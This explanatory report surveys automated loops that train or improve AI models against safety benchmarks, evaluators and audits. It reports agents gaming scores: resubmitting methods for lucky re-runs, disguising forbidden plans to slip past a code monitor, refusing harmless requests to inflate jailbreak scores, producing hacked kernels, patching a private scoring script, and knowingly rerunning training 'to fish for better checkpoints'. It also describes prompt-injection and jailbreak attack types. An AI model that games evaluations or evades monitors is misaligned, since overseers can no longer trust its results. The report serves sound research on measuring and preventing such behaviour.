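Suppose method A closes 90%, 10% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, and method B closes 35% on each. A has the higher ordinary average (36.7% against 35%), but B has the higher geometric mean (35% against 20.8%). The geometric mean also rises more when a method improves its weakest results. Raising one of A's 10% results to 20% adds 5.4 points to its geometric mean, while raising its 90% result to 100% adds only 0.7. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below the untrained level gets a geometric mean of zero.

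This rule can also discard small real gains. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so near a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, or 7% of the headroom. A method that truly closes 5% of the headroom on one benchmark would appear to close none of it about a quarter of the time, and would then lose its whole score.

### One benchmark at a time

To test whether the number of benchmarks mattered, the researchers ran one team on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. The team was scored only on the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, where its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom. The same method was also tried on two tests from Tensor Trust, a set of attacks collected through an online game. It closed −11.9% of the headroom on the first, meaning the model did worse than before training, and 2.0% on the second.

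But on a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which the loop had not optimised either, the method closed 69.4%. Attacks in Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent hide an instruction in data or in a tool's output, whereas attackers in Tensor Trust try to make a model reveal a secret or grant access. The method may have taught the model to resist only the first kind of attack. InjecAgent was the main experiment's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so testing on it alone would have made this narrow method look general. The method would have scored zero on the main experiment's three-benchmark measure.

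The researchers repeated the comparison on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies. Each of the three teams, with eight agents apiece, optimised a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods, of which the loop trained and scored 453. The best method from each team's median agent closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

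The researchers then tested each team's winner on three scores the team had not optimised. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in the web version of their report that one of these scores was the share of harmless prompts the model answered. A model that refused more would lose points there and gain them on the jailbreak tests, so the average could stay near zero even if some of the improvement transferred. But one score rose and two fell, so at least one of the other jailbreak scores must have fallen.

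### How refusing more raised the score

HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The researchers therefore added a check that rejects a method if the trained model answers too few harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

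Without the gate, the loop would have favoured these models, and further search would probably have found ones that refused even more. Adding more jailbreak benchmarks of the same kind would not have helped, because refusing raises the score on all of them. A set of benchmarks can stop a shortcut only if the shortcut loses points on at least one of them.

### Several benchmarks together

In the main experiment, the loop improved the combined score on every failure.

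| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting, under pressure, what the model says in a neutral setting | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
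| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. If training had no effect on those benchmarks, all ten would improve by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

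Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones than others. The held-out benchmark for hallucination was a separate dataset, while the one for power seeking consisted of unseen games from a benchmark whose other games the loop had optimised. The researchers chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the optimised ones, so a fix for lying under pressure, for instance, did not also have to stop a model from lying when told to.

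For two further checks, they picked the leading method with the best held-out score on each failure. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the held-out gains persisted. They also ran Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another grades the worst of it from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

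These results show that gains from optimising several benchmarks can carry over to new tests. They are weaker evidence that the number of benchmarks made the difference, because the researchers held the single-benchmark methods to a higher standard. In the main experiment, a method passed if it beat the untrained model on one held-out benchmark, and the narrow prompt-injection method would have met that standard too. Running Petri on the winners of the single-benchmark runs would give a fairer comparison.

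### What the capability check let through

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, so the loop also tested every method on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

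On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about things like format, all ten winning methods lowered the score. For five failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that all ten were. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary of the experiment that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The full report more carefully says that the check can only rule out a collapse.

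Even using all 541 IFEval prompts would reduce the smallest detectable drop only to about seven points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt, as the second version of the Ladder does, would detect smaller losses. Every method in this experiment started from the same untrained model, so the losses did not accumulate. But a loop that keeps training its latest winner and compares each candidate only with that winner could lose ten points in every round without failing the check.

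### Where the audit gains levelled off

For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different places on the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn audits per method. Lower scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
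| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods ranked near the middle achieved nearly all of the audit gain. On prompt injection, they gained 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. On deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner, but the difference was within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model significantly worse than no training did, even though it slightly raised the benchmark score.

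Chen, Wen and Kirchner offer three explanations but have not tested which is right. The benchmarks may not be able to produce any more general improvement. The small models may already be close to the safest behaviour they can reach with 30 minutes of training. Or the gains may continue, but too slowly for an experiment with four methods per failure to detect.

On prompt injection, part of the reason is probably that the winner's score of 2.1 was already close to the minimum of 1. This cannot explain the deception result, because a score of 5.7 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The winner had already closed 82% of the headroom on the deception benchmarks, so for this model and training budget, optimising the benchmarks further would probably not improve the audit scores much. On average, the runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, so much of the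 later search may have done little for behaviour outside the benchmarks.

### Cheating and lucky re-runs

After the runs, another monitor read the records behind all 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), a far lower rate than in BAITBENCH. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the code monitor. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 methods won, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

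The true rate of cheating may be higher, since a Claude model was checking other Claude models. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its attempts to cheat in its written reasoning.

Even without re-runs, luck probably inflated the winners' benchmark scores, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

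### Optimising the audit itself

In three further runs, Petri supplied the score instead of the benchmarks. Two of them gave twelve agents a week each to improve larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, on ten kinds of harm at once. A plain geometric mean would have given zero to any method that failed to improve one of the ten. The researchers therefore used

(m / 10) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on the m kinds of harm that improved)

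Under this formula, a small improvement on one more kind of harm can lower a method's score. If a method closes half of the headroom on nine kinds of harm and leaves the tenth unchanged, it scores 45%. If it also closes 1% on the tenth, its score falls to 34%, and it has to close about 17% there before the score rises above 45%. The winning GLM method had its weakest result on harmful uplift, which means giving practical help with harmful projects. Closing 9.4% of that headroom raised its score only from 21.4 to 21.6. The formula therefore gave agents little reason to work on harmful uplift, which was the harm that submissions most often made worse. It may also be hard to reduce without refusing more requests.

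Refusal was again the easiest way to raise the score. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more than before training. In the GLM run, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed this check. The highest-scoring of them reached 48.0, more than twice the winner's score, and closed 43.2% of the headroom on harmful uplift. Its over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.05 for the winner and 1.01 for the untrained model. The run's final score therefore depended heavily on where the researchers set the limit, and some developers might accept that much extra refusal.

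The winners of both week-long runs only just passed this gate. The GLM winner was exactly at the limit, and the Qwen winner passed by 0.001, well within the measurement error. When refusing more raises the score and a loop tries hundreds of candidates, the winner is likely to be one that refuses as much as the gate allows, or one whose refusals the audit happened to underestimate. The IFEval losses may have a similar cause, since several were nearly as large as the check allowed.

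In the third run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes the loop's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

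This comparison favours the loop. Sonnet 5's result comes from the best of more than 50 candidates, selected using the same audit that scored it, so the 65% partly reflects luck and anything that particular judge happens to score highly. An auditor that invents scenarios gives a loop little to memorise, but any bias in the judge stays the same across conversations. Production training also has to cover many behaviours that the audit does not score. The run shows that a weaker model can quickly improve a stronger one on a broad automated audit, but the improved model could still be much less safe in use than the released one.

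### What one run can show

One run is enough to show that a failure can happen. The prompt-injection team found a method that did very well on one benchmark and badly on two others. But estimating how often a single benchmark leads to such a method, or how much each additional benchmark helps, would take more runs. The jailbreak teams add three more winning methods, but the 24 agents are not 24 independent trials, because agents in a team normally build on one another's results.

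Another comparison shows how much results can vary between runs. The researchers reran the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed, running each version once. The full system closed 23.3% of the headroom after 150 methods, compared with 17.1% without the forum where agents shared results and 29.4% without internet access but with a saved literature survey. Losing internet access probably did not help the agents, and the researchers report that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps.

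Differences were larger, and so more convincing, in another set of sycophancy runs, where the benchmarks stayed the same but the researchers restricted the training methods. When agents could only train a model to imitate example answers, the best result was 4.5% with data they made themselves and 6.0% with public data. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised the best result to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Under the tightest restrictions, one benchmark, which tests whether a model sides with users in personal disputes, barely improved and kept the geometric mean low. The restrictions on training methods caused the low score, but an outside observer could have mistaken it for a limit of the benchmarks.

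In the best-replicated comparison, 30 runs that started from human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The 30 human ideas came from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas, but the researchers could not test and revise theirs, while each agent team kept the best of about 150 attempts.

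### Where several benchmarks are not available

Using several benchmarks works only where they already exist. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and that the experiment left out other failures, such as political bias. For less well-defined research, even choosing a score is difficult. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents optimised often matched the task's purpose poorly.

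The benchmarks also have to fail in different ways. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and that AI systems with shared weights or training data may make similar errors. In the August experiment, the agents, the code monitor, the auditor and the audit's judge were all Claude models. Adding another test with a Claude judge would therefore probably reveal fewer new errors than one with fixed scoring rules or human graders.

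## Hidden scores and evaluators that improve during the run

When benchmarks share a flaw or do not exist, the designers of a loop can still control how much of the evaluator an agent sees, or let the evaluator change during the run. AIDE², released in September 2026, hides the score used to select which changes to keep. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, released in June, replaces its evaluators as its agents improve.

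### How AIDE² hides its score

AIDE² comes from Weco AI, a company that sells AI research agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, much as in Karpathy's experiment. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. Each round has four steps:

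1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks. On each one it edits a program, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money.
3. It submits one program per task, and a private test scores that program on data the research agent has never seen.
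4. The average private score becomes the version's grade. If it is the highest so far, the next round starts from this version.

For T tasks, the grade of a research agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) × (sum of the private scores of the programs that a submits)

An agent that submits programs suited only to the public test gets a poor grade, so the outer loop favours agents that avoid this. Because the budget is fixed, an agent cannot raise its grade by spending more. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, contest-style algorithm problems and improvements to other agents' code, so it is harder for an agent to win with a trick that suits only one kind of task.

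Only the research agent's code changed, meaning its search strategy, prompts and memory. Every version ran on Gemini 3 Flash with the same weights. The outer agent was Weco's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, and it did not change either. The improved agents therefore did none of the rewriting in the main run.

### What AIDE² gained

The main run took eight days and produced 100 versions, including the first. The loop accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

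The highest of many noisy grades is partly due to luck, so four benchmarks that the loop never used provide better evidence. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research projects. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, has a single task, which is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model.

| Benchmark | First version | Version 47 | Final version (85) | Human-built agent |
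|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final version beat the first on all four by more than two standard errors. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and far less on FML-Bench. The weather result looks large but comes from only three runs of one task. The final version found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once.

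The last two accepted rewrites raised the grade further, but of the scores on the four outside benchmarks, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved between versions 47 and 85. Much of the gain that carried over to outside benchmarks had come earlier.

Some of the gain came from shorter prompts. The first version put its whole history into each prompt, and the final one used a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench by the end of a run. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts. FML-Bench limited the number of steps instead, which may help explain why the final version had no real lead over the human-built agent there.

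The new code also helped other models, though unevenly. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash running the final version scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, more than the stronger Claude Fable 5 running the first version (1796). On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either version.

For the gains to compound, an improved agent would also have to be better at running the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting version 47 in charge of the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent in charge in three others. After 50 rounds, the average grade was 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-built agent, but grades varied too much between runs to show whether either agent was better.

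### Gaming and the limits of hiding

The researchers also measured reward hacking on a kind of task the loop had not used, in which agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a graphics card's calculations. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used each kernel in training a real model. They counted it as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

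The first version produced hacks on 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and model (55%), version 47 on 15 (39%) and the final version on 12 (32%). The human-built agent produced hacks on 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but with so few combinations, the final version's lower rate than the human-built agent's could easily be chance.

This measure also counts kernels that an agent tuned in good faith to the isolated test, so it covers overfitting as well as gaming. An agent that found fewer speedups would also have a lower rate. It is unclear which rewrites caused the fall. One added to every code-writing prompt a reminder that a private test would score the result. Warnings had only a small effect in BAITBENCH, so the reminder may not explain much of the fall.

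The hidden score's contribution is also uncertain. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so a loop that selected on the public score might have kept them. But chance alone could produce many such cases. If a rewrite is exactly as good as the current version and the two scores have independent noise, it will win on the public score half of the times it loses on the hidden one. Measuring the benefit of hiding the score would require a comparison run that selected on the public score.

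The score was hidden only from the research agent. The outer agent read the grade of every version, so over 99 rewrites it could have gradually fitted the private tests. The final version also patched one task's private scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. Still, part of the rise in the grade may come from this repair, and a loop that can change private scoring could also change it in a harmful way.

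### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

A hidden score is still fixed, so the loop can saturate it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by improving the evaluator as well. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

Their system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains an agent that does a task, such as writing papers, an evaluator that judges such work, and a third agent that edits the workspace's code, including its own. The search works like this:

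1. The program freezes the current evaluator, which then judges every candidate until the next checkpoint. This period is an epoch.
2. The search either edits a workspace to make a new one or tests an existing one on another task. It prefers to edit workspaces whose descendants have done well, because some edits pay off only later.
3. The edited workspaces contain edited evaluators. The program tests these challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
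4. At the checkpoint, a challenger replaces the evaluator if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the old one.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

Freezing the evaluator during each epoch holds all of that epoch's candidates to the same standard. If the evaluator changed between candidates, a higher score might only mean that the evaluator had become more lenient. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a review of safety in self-improving systems, recommends the further check of rescoring saved candidates with the old and new evaluators under the same conditions, which separates changes in the evaluator from changes in the system.

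The anchor keeps the judge from drifting. Without it, an evaluator and a writer could improve their results together by agreeing that everything the writer produces is excellent. To avoid promoting a lucky challenger, the program compares cautious estimates of accuracy. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, it uses the

5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

where Beta is a probability distribution over the evaluator's true accuracy. A challenger with five right answers out of five gets about 0.61. An evaluator with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73 and keeps its place.

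Erasing the old scores lets the new evaluator change the ranking. In a control run that kept them, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the order of the candidates (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). After erasure, the search retests old candidates only when it returns to them. The gaps between checkpoints double, so a search with 12,288 evaluations redoes at most about 25,000 scores. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, it could have to redo about 75 million.

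### Results on coding

Code can already be checked with tests, so the evolving evaluator was added alongside them, as a reviewer that read patches and judged whether to accept them. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, the search with a reviewer found an agent that solved 71.7% of the held-out tasks, against 69.9% for a search with fixed evaluation, a difference of three tasks out of 166. The clearer benefit was that the search with a reviewer used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. Iacob and colleagues attribute this to the reviewer needing only a single query, while a test requires the agent to work through the whole task.

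A later experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The new design's best agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the fixed design's best passed 21 (75.0%). Here the new design used more tokens to find its best agent, 587 million compared with 429 million. But the fixed search went on to use 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better agent, which fits the claim that progress under fixed evaluation eventually stalls.

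It is less clear whether better reviewing explains the result. The winning coder appeared after three of the eleven reviewer replacements. Until the last replacement, the promoted reviewers accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of correct ones. Work on the reviewer could have improved the coder even when the reviewer's verdicts were poor, because 83% of the accepted code changes in this run affected code that the two shared, or both roles at once.

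Changing the test can help even without a learned judge. In another experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers put larger obstacles in its way as the search went on. When the resulting agents had to design rewards for jumping, a skill the search had not scored, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five searches without them.

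### What acceptance by model reviewers shows

Paper writing had no benchmark, so the evolving evaluator supplied the whole score. The writer wrote each paper from its title and abstract. The evaluator was a reviewer anchored to past decisions on human-written papers. Afterwards, four model reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted and how often that reviewer agreed with the past decisions on human-written papers.

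| Reviewer | Writer from fixed search | Best writer from evolving search | Human papers | Agreement with past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from Sakana AI | 1 | 5 | 13 | 63 |
| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier system | 12 | 40 | 25 | 73 |
| Reviewer from the fixed search | 64 | 86 | 45 | 88 |
| Reviewer from the evolving search | 10 | 31 | 32 | 80 |
| Mean for AI-written papers | 21.8 | 40.5 | | |

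The best writer took five times as much search as the fixed one, but another writer from the evolving search reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount of search as the fixed one. Excluding the reviewer that had developed alongside the writer, the mean still rose from about 26% to 44%, so the writer had learned something that several reviewers reward.

It is unclear whether the papers were any better. The most accurate reviewer accepted 86% of the AI-written papers and only 45% of the human ones, although the AI writer began as a single call to a language model, worked from only a title and an abstract, and had no experiments of its own to report. This suggests that the reviewers responded to how a paper reads and had little ability to check whether its results were true. They had matched past decisions on human papers, whose authors had usually done the work they described.

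The four reviewers had different prompts and code, but they were less independent than that suggests because all of them ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, warns that agents may over-optimise for a judge's hidden biases, and four judges built on one model probably share many of them. Some of the writer's accepted edits were mundane. One set a longer target length, and another recovered papers that had been lost inside stray formatting.

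No person read the papers. A blind comparison by experts with access to the original studies would be a much better test of quality than a fifth model reviewer.

Iacob and colleagues did address the leniency towards AI-written papers. After a replacement, they collected the AI papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and scored new reviewers by

½ × (share of accepted human papers that it accepts) + ¼ × (share of rejected human papers that it rejects) + ¼ × (share of collected AI papers that it rejects)

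The rule does not reward blanket rejection, because a reviewer that rejects everything scores ½, the same as one that accepts everything. The rule produced the reviewer in the last row of reviewers, which accepted human and AI papers at nearly the same rate. Its agreement with past decisions was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer before it. But the rule treats every collected AI paper as bad, and nobody had checked whether they all were. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two groups of papers were equally good.

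### Mixed results on proofs

For mathematical proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades on solutions to Olympiad problems. The best prover from the evolving search averaged 4.33 marks out of 7 on 20 new problems, compared with 3.73 for the prover from the fixed search and 4.07 for one built by hand. The standard errors are about 0.4, so none of these differences is conclusive. The best prover also took four times as much search to find as the fixed search's prover. Another prover, found with less than half that much search, only matched the fixed search's score.

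All three graders gave the hand-built prover full marks on 55% of the problems. The best evolved prover averaged 48.3%, with 60% from the grader that had evolved in the same search and 40% and 45% from the other two. With 20 problems, the gap between its own grader and the others is only three or four proofs, but it is what one would expect if the prover had partly learned to write proofs that score well with that grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover's average score falls to 4.03, just below the hand-built prover's 4.08.

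### Whether the loop escapes its benchmark

Replacing the evaluator gets a loop past one kind of limit. In a trial with a smaller model, a writer that faced the same reviewer throughout ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted, so the score could no longer be used to separate good changes from bad ones. When the reviewer was replaced during the run, the acceptance rate ended at about 90%, which left some room to rank candidates.

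The anchor also limits how many times the evaluator can be replaced. If the anchor has N equally weighted examples and the program compares evaluators on all of them, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. An anchor of 100 papers allows at most 100, and usually far fewer, since one good challenger may get many more examples right at once.

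Long before that, the anchor may stop ranking better evaluators higher. Suppose that five of the 100 past decisions were mistakes. A perfect reviewer would score 95, but one that reproduced three of the mistakes and got everything else right would score 98, so the program would select the worse reviewer. The anchor also can't measure whether an evaluator detects a fault that is absent from its examples. If every paper in the set reports real experiments, for instance, the ability to detect invented ones won't raise an evaluator's score.

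Iacob and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but "confines them to its own decision boundary", and that further gains must come from objectives added on top. Their rule about AI-written papers is such an objective. The reviewer learned from it a distinction that was absent from the labels, but the distinction came from people, who had decided that those papers should count as bad.

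The loop turned labels on existing papers into a score for new ones, which a fixed benchmark of human papers could not do directly. This let it optimise a task that had no test, and in that sense the claim that it escapes its benchmark is right. But how good the new score can become still depends on the labels, on what the model has already learned about good papers, and on any rules that people add.

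Other designs keep a similar reference. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises its own checks. The paper's review of earlier work finds that improved evaluators still had to pass an external benchmark, a formal verifier, labelled examples or human judgement. A formal verifier is the least restrictive of these within its field. Lean, for example, is not limited to a list of labelled proofs and can check one unlike any it has checked before, but it does not determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

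For papers and similar work, fresh human labels would raise the limit on gains. But collecting them during the run would bring back the human judgement that full automation is supposed to remove. The run would not need these labels if agents could write good tests themselves.

### Agents that write benchmarks

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build benchmarks. Each of nine agents had three hours, $100 for its own work and $100 for trial runs to build a test of coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then used the finished tests to rank 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks.

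The best test put about 75% of the pairs of models in the same order as the established benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and the highest possible score was 91% because the benchmarks don't all rank the models the same way. A simpler test, made of 120 public questions drawn at random within quotas that people had set for each source, ordered 68% of the pairs correctly. On the same models, only four of the eight agents whose tests ran to completion beat it. In coding, the random sample ordered 75% of pairs correctly, more than any agent's test, although its results covered one model fewer.

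The agents could also fit their tests to the benchmarks they had seen. Claude Fable 5.1's test was the closest match to the scores on the visible benchmarks, but not to those on the hidden ones. Grok 4.7 chose weights that reproduced the known ranking, and put almost all the weight for office work on six of the 20 questions. An improvement loop would need a more precise test than these, because the candidates it compares are more alike than the 13 models.

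Benchmarks written by models can also be too easy. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 write benchmarks for research agents and revise them over ten rounds. The best benchmark it wrote without human direction was nearly saturated, with Muse Spark scoring 90 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scoring 98. A one-sentence instruction from a person helped little. When people wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, Muse Spark scored 43.5 and Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark.

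An agent can lower every score by writing impossible tasks, so a hard benchmark is not necessarily a good one. A separate judge therefore checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness. In one run, the judge rejected the hardest version yet because it was infeasible. The loop went back to an earlier version and later found a harder one that passed. In another case, the judge found that a benchmark's files gave away the answers. Leaked answers and easy questions both produce high scores, so the scores alone would not have exposed the leak. But the judge was also Muse Spark, so it may have missed mistakes that it would make itself.

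More time may help agents get the difficulty right, because they have to run a model on a task to find out how hard it is and then adjust the task. It helped when Luo and colleagues had agents write training tasks, where the strongest agent's score nearly tripled with the longer time limit.

The agent in *Benchmark Factory* (2026) builds coding tests from a software team's past changes and accepts a test only if a set of known models ranks in the expected order on it. This filters out many broken tests without human labels. But the agent keeps repairing a test until the expected order appears, so the result could reflect quirks of those models. The check would also reject a test that correctly showed the expected order was wrong.

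## Telling a measurement limit from a limit of the model

An improvement loop that stalls looks much the same whatever the cause. For example, the Red Queen search with fixed evaluation stopped finding better agents for long software tasks. The evaluator may have been the limit, but the model may also have stopped producing useful ideas.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out why progress has stalled, a developer can change one part of the loop, keep the rest the same, and see whether progress resumes, since each explanation predicts a different result.

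| What the loop lacks | Change that should restart progress | Sign in the existing records |
|---|---|---|
| A good score | A more accurate evaluator, with the same agent | Careful retests show that some rejected candidates were better than the accepted ones |
| Ability | A stronger model, with the same evaluator and budget | Retests find no better candidates |
| Compute | More or longer experiments, with the same agent | The budget runs out while promising candidates are still untested |
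| Data | New training data, with the same method | Trained models fail mostly on material that the data did not cover |

A single change can mislead, because the agent and the score interact. Suppose a loop picks the top scorer from ten proposals each round. The proposals' true effects average zero with a spread of s, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between score and true effect is then s/√(s² + σ²), and the expected gain per round is

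1.54 × s² / √(s² + σ²)

With s at one point and σ at five, the loop gains 0.3 points a round. A test with no noise would raise that to 1.5. A stronger model whose proposals vary twice as much would raise it to 1.1 with the original noisy test, because larger improvements are also easier to detect. A developer who tried only the stronger model would see the gain nearly quadruple and might conclude that the test had not been limiting progress, even though removing the noise as well would raise the gain to 3.1 points.

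*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* describes a fairly clear measurement limit. Developers often train a model first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that, across hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, a model's score after the first stage did not reliably predict its final result, even though picking the highest scorer at that point seems natural. Some models that the first stage had improved ended up substantially worse than if they had skipped it. Two other measures were strong predictors: the loss on held-out reasoning examples, and how often at least one of many attempts was right. A developer who switches to one of these measures can choose better from the same set of models.

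A speed contest on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 varied the model instead. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the testers ran each solution 200 times, so luck had little effect on the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, and all their runs shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Claude Fable found new improvements to a faster solution that the other two had failed to improve. As the title indicates, Fable was also the best at gaming the task, so evaluators need to audit a stronger model's higher score before attributing it to ability.

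Several limits can hold back a loop at once. *AIRA2* (2026) describes a research agent from Meta with three additions: many graphics cards working in parallel, a hidden and consistent evaluation, and agents that debug their work interactively instead of answering in one turn. The researchers removed each addition in turn and found that the system needed all three. Earlier work had reported that long searches overfit their validation data, but the Meta team traced this to noise in the evaluation, not to memorisation. Extending the run from 24 to 72 hours raised the agent's average percentile on a set of Kaggle competitions only from 81.5 to 83.1.

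### A clear score and no new method

InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, tests whether agents can invent something when the score is clear. In the task described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-card time to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

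On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Comparing scores at similar training times and counting only the part of the method within the task's scope reduces the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated near-identical training runs until one scored well. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely inflate the score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The score was therefore noisy enough to exploit, but noise probably doesn't explain why the agents failed to find a method as good as SDPO. Such a method would have gained almost three times as much as Sol's did on the generous assessment, so the agents would almost certainly have noticed it.

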